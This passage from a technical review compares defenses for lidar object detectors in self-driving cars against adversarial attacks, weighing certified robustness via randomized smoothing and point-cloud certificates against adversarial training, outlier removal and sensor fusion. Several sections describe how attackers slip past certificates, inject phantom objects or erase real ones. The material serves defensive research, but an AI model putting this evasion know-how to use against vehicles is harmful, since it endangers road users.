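Fewer runs are enough if a smaller certified radius is acceptable. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that image classifiers usually need about 100,000 runs per input, but that 100 to 1,000 times fewer still give an adequate radius. This is possible because the radius falls much more slowly than the number of runs. If all N runs agree and the allowed error is 0.001, the winning label has a probability of at least 0.001^(1/N). The largest possible radius is then 3.8 times the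 noise level for 100,000 runs, 2.5 times for 1,000 and 1.5 times for 100.

Another way to save time is to certify in advance. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish certifying a test set, which can take as long as necessary, from checking each input while the system operates. Even for a test set, smoothing takes so much computation that researchers typically evaluate it on only 1 per cent of the standard ImageNet validation images.

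Even with certification in advance, the vehicle must still take a vote over repeated runs on every frame, and a small vote is least reliable under attack. The certificate guarantees only that the right answer remains more likely than the wrong one, and the margin may be as little as 51 to 49 per cent. At that margin, a vote of 100 runs would pick the wrong answer about 38 per cent of the time.

### What a certificate is worth

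Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. An attacked input can also receive a certificate, so a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place or whether the answer is right. They note that a classifier that assigns the same label to everything would earn a certificate for every input. The same would be true of a detector that always reported an empty road.

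They also argue that certificates can help attackers by revealing which nearby inputs are not worth trying, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. An attacker can avoid a certificate by making a kind of change it does not cover. This is easy on a lidar, since adding one point puts the cloud outside any certificate for shifts. They worry more broadly about "security theater", in which customers hear the word "guarantee" and drop their other protections. They accept that partial protection has value, but expect the way researchers present it to mislead people.

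Mangal and colleagues had made the case for certificates two years earlier, arguing that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on real robustness and depends on which attacks existed at the time of the test. Lidar results support this argument, since the rotation that had seemed to protect PointPillars failed once the attacker took it into account. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PointCert, cite adaptive attacks on point-cloud classifiers that succeeded every time against defenses based on adversarial training. No later attack within the stated budget can overturn a sound certificate, although certificates computed by sampling have a small error rate.

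That reply holds only if the proof and the software are correct. FreqCert's proof has gaps, and Cullen and colleagues note that researchers have attacked differential privacy, which also relies on proofs, by exploiting how its software rounds numbers.

Attacked inputs can have certificates, but this objection to certification is weaker than it looks. Suppose the attacker can change at most r points, and the frame the vehicle receives has a certificate for r changes. The clean frame is then within the certified range, so the detector gives the same answer as it would have without the attack, and nobody needs to know whether one took place. Cullen and colleagues agree that the answer stays constant if the attacker's limit is known, but add that it may still be wrong.

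Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the certificate covers the largest change a real attacker can make. Experiments have measured that limit for particular lidar sensors, and the certificates fall far short of it. Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict as long as inputs with different labels are far enough apart. That condition fails for most cars under laser attack, because a frame with a car at 20 metres differs from one without it by 500 points, and the attacker can change more than that. On present evidence, Cullen and colleagues are right about laser attacks, but the argument for certificates holds for smaller changes.

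### Which defense suits which budget

Against shifts of a few centimetres, adversarial training with BAFT is the obvious first choice, because it adds no computing time when the detector is running and did not lower average clean accuracy. For PointPillars, removing the offset features may help more. Engineers who need a proof can use Gaussian smoothing on isolated objects, but not on whole frames.

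Rotation certificates suit this budget for turned objects, and engineers can compute them before deployment. For unusual cargo on the roof, training on random objects is the first defense to try.

Outlier removal is a fast defense against scattered false points because it deletes most isolated points. It suits lidars that randomize their timing, which prevents an attacker from arranging the false points into a shape. For a nearby car and up to about 10 added points, voting over 20 groups could in principle also prove that the added points don't change the detection.

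Neither input purification nor any existing certificate protects against a phantom object made of hundreds of points. A lidar with randomized timing protects against it better than any change to the detector. With an older lidar, the engineer can train the detector on rendered phantoms that keep the flaws of real attacks, and require a second sensor to confirm an object before the vehicle brakes hard. Requiring confirmation makes it easier to hide a real object, so it is suitable only where phantoms are the greater danger.

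When an attack removes a whole object from the point cloud, the vehicle needs evidence from outside the point cloud. The most practical source is a camera or radar that can report an object on its own, and the other is a lidar that provides its full waveform. Memory of earlier frames can bridge a gap of perhaps half a second.
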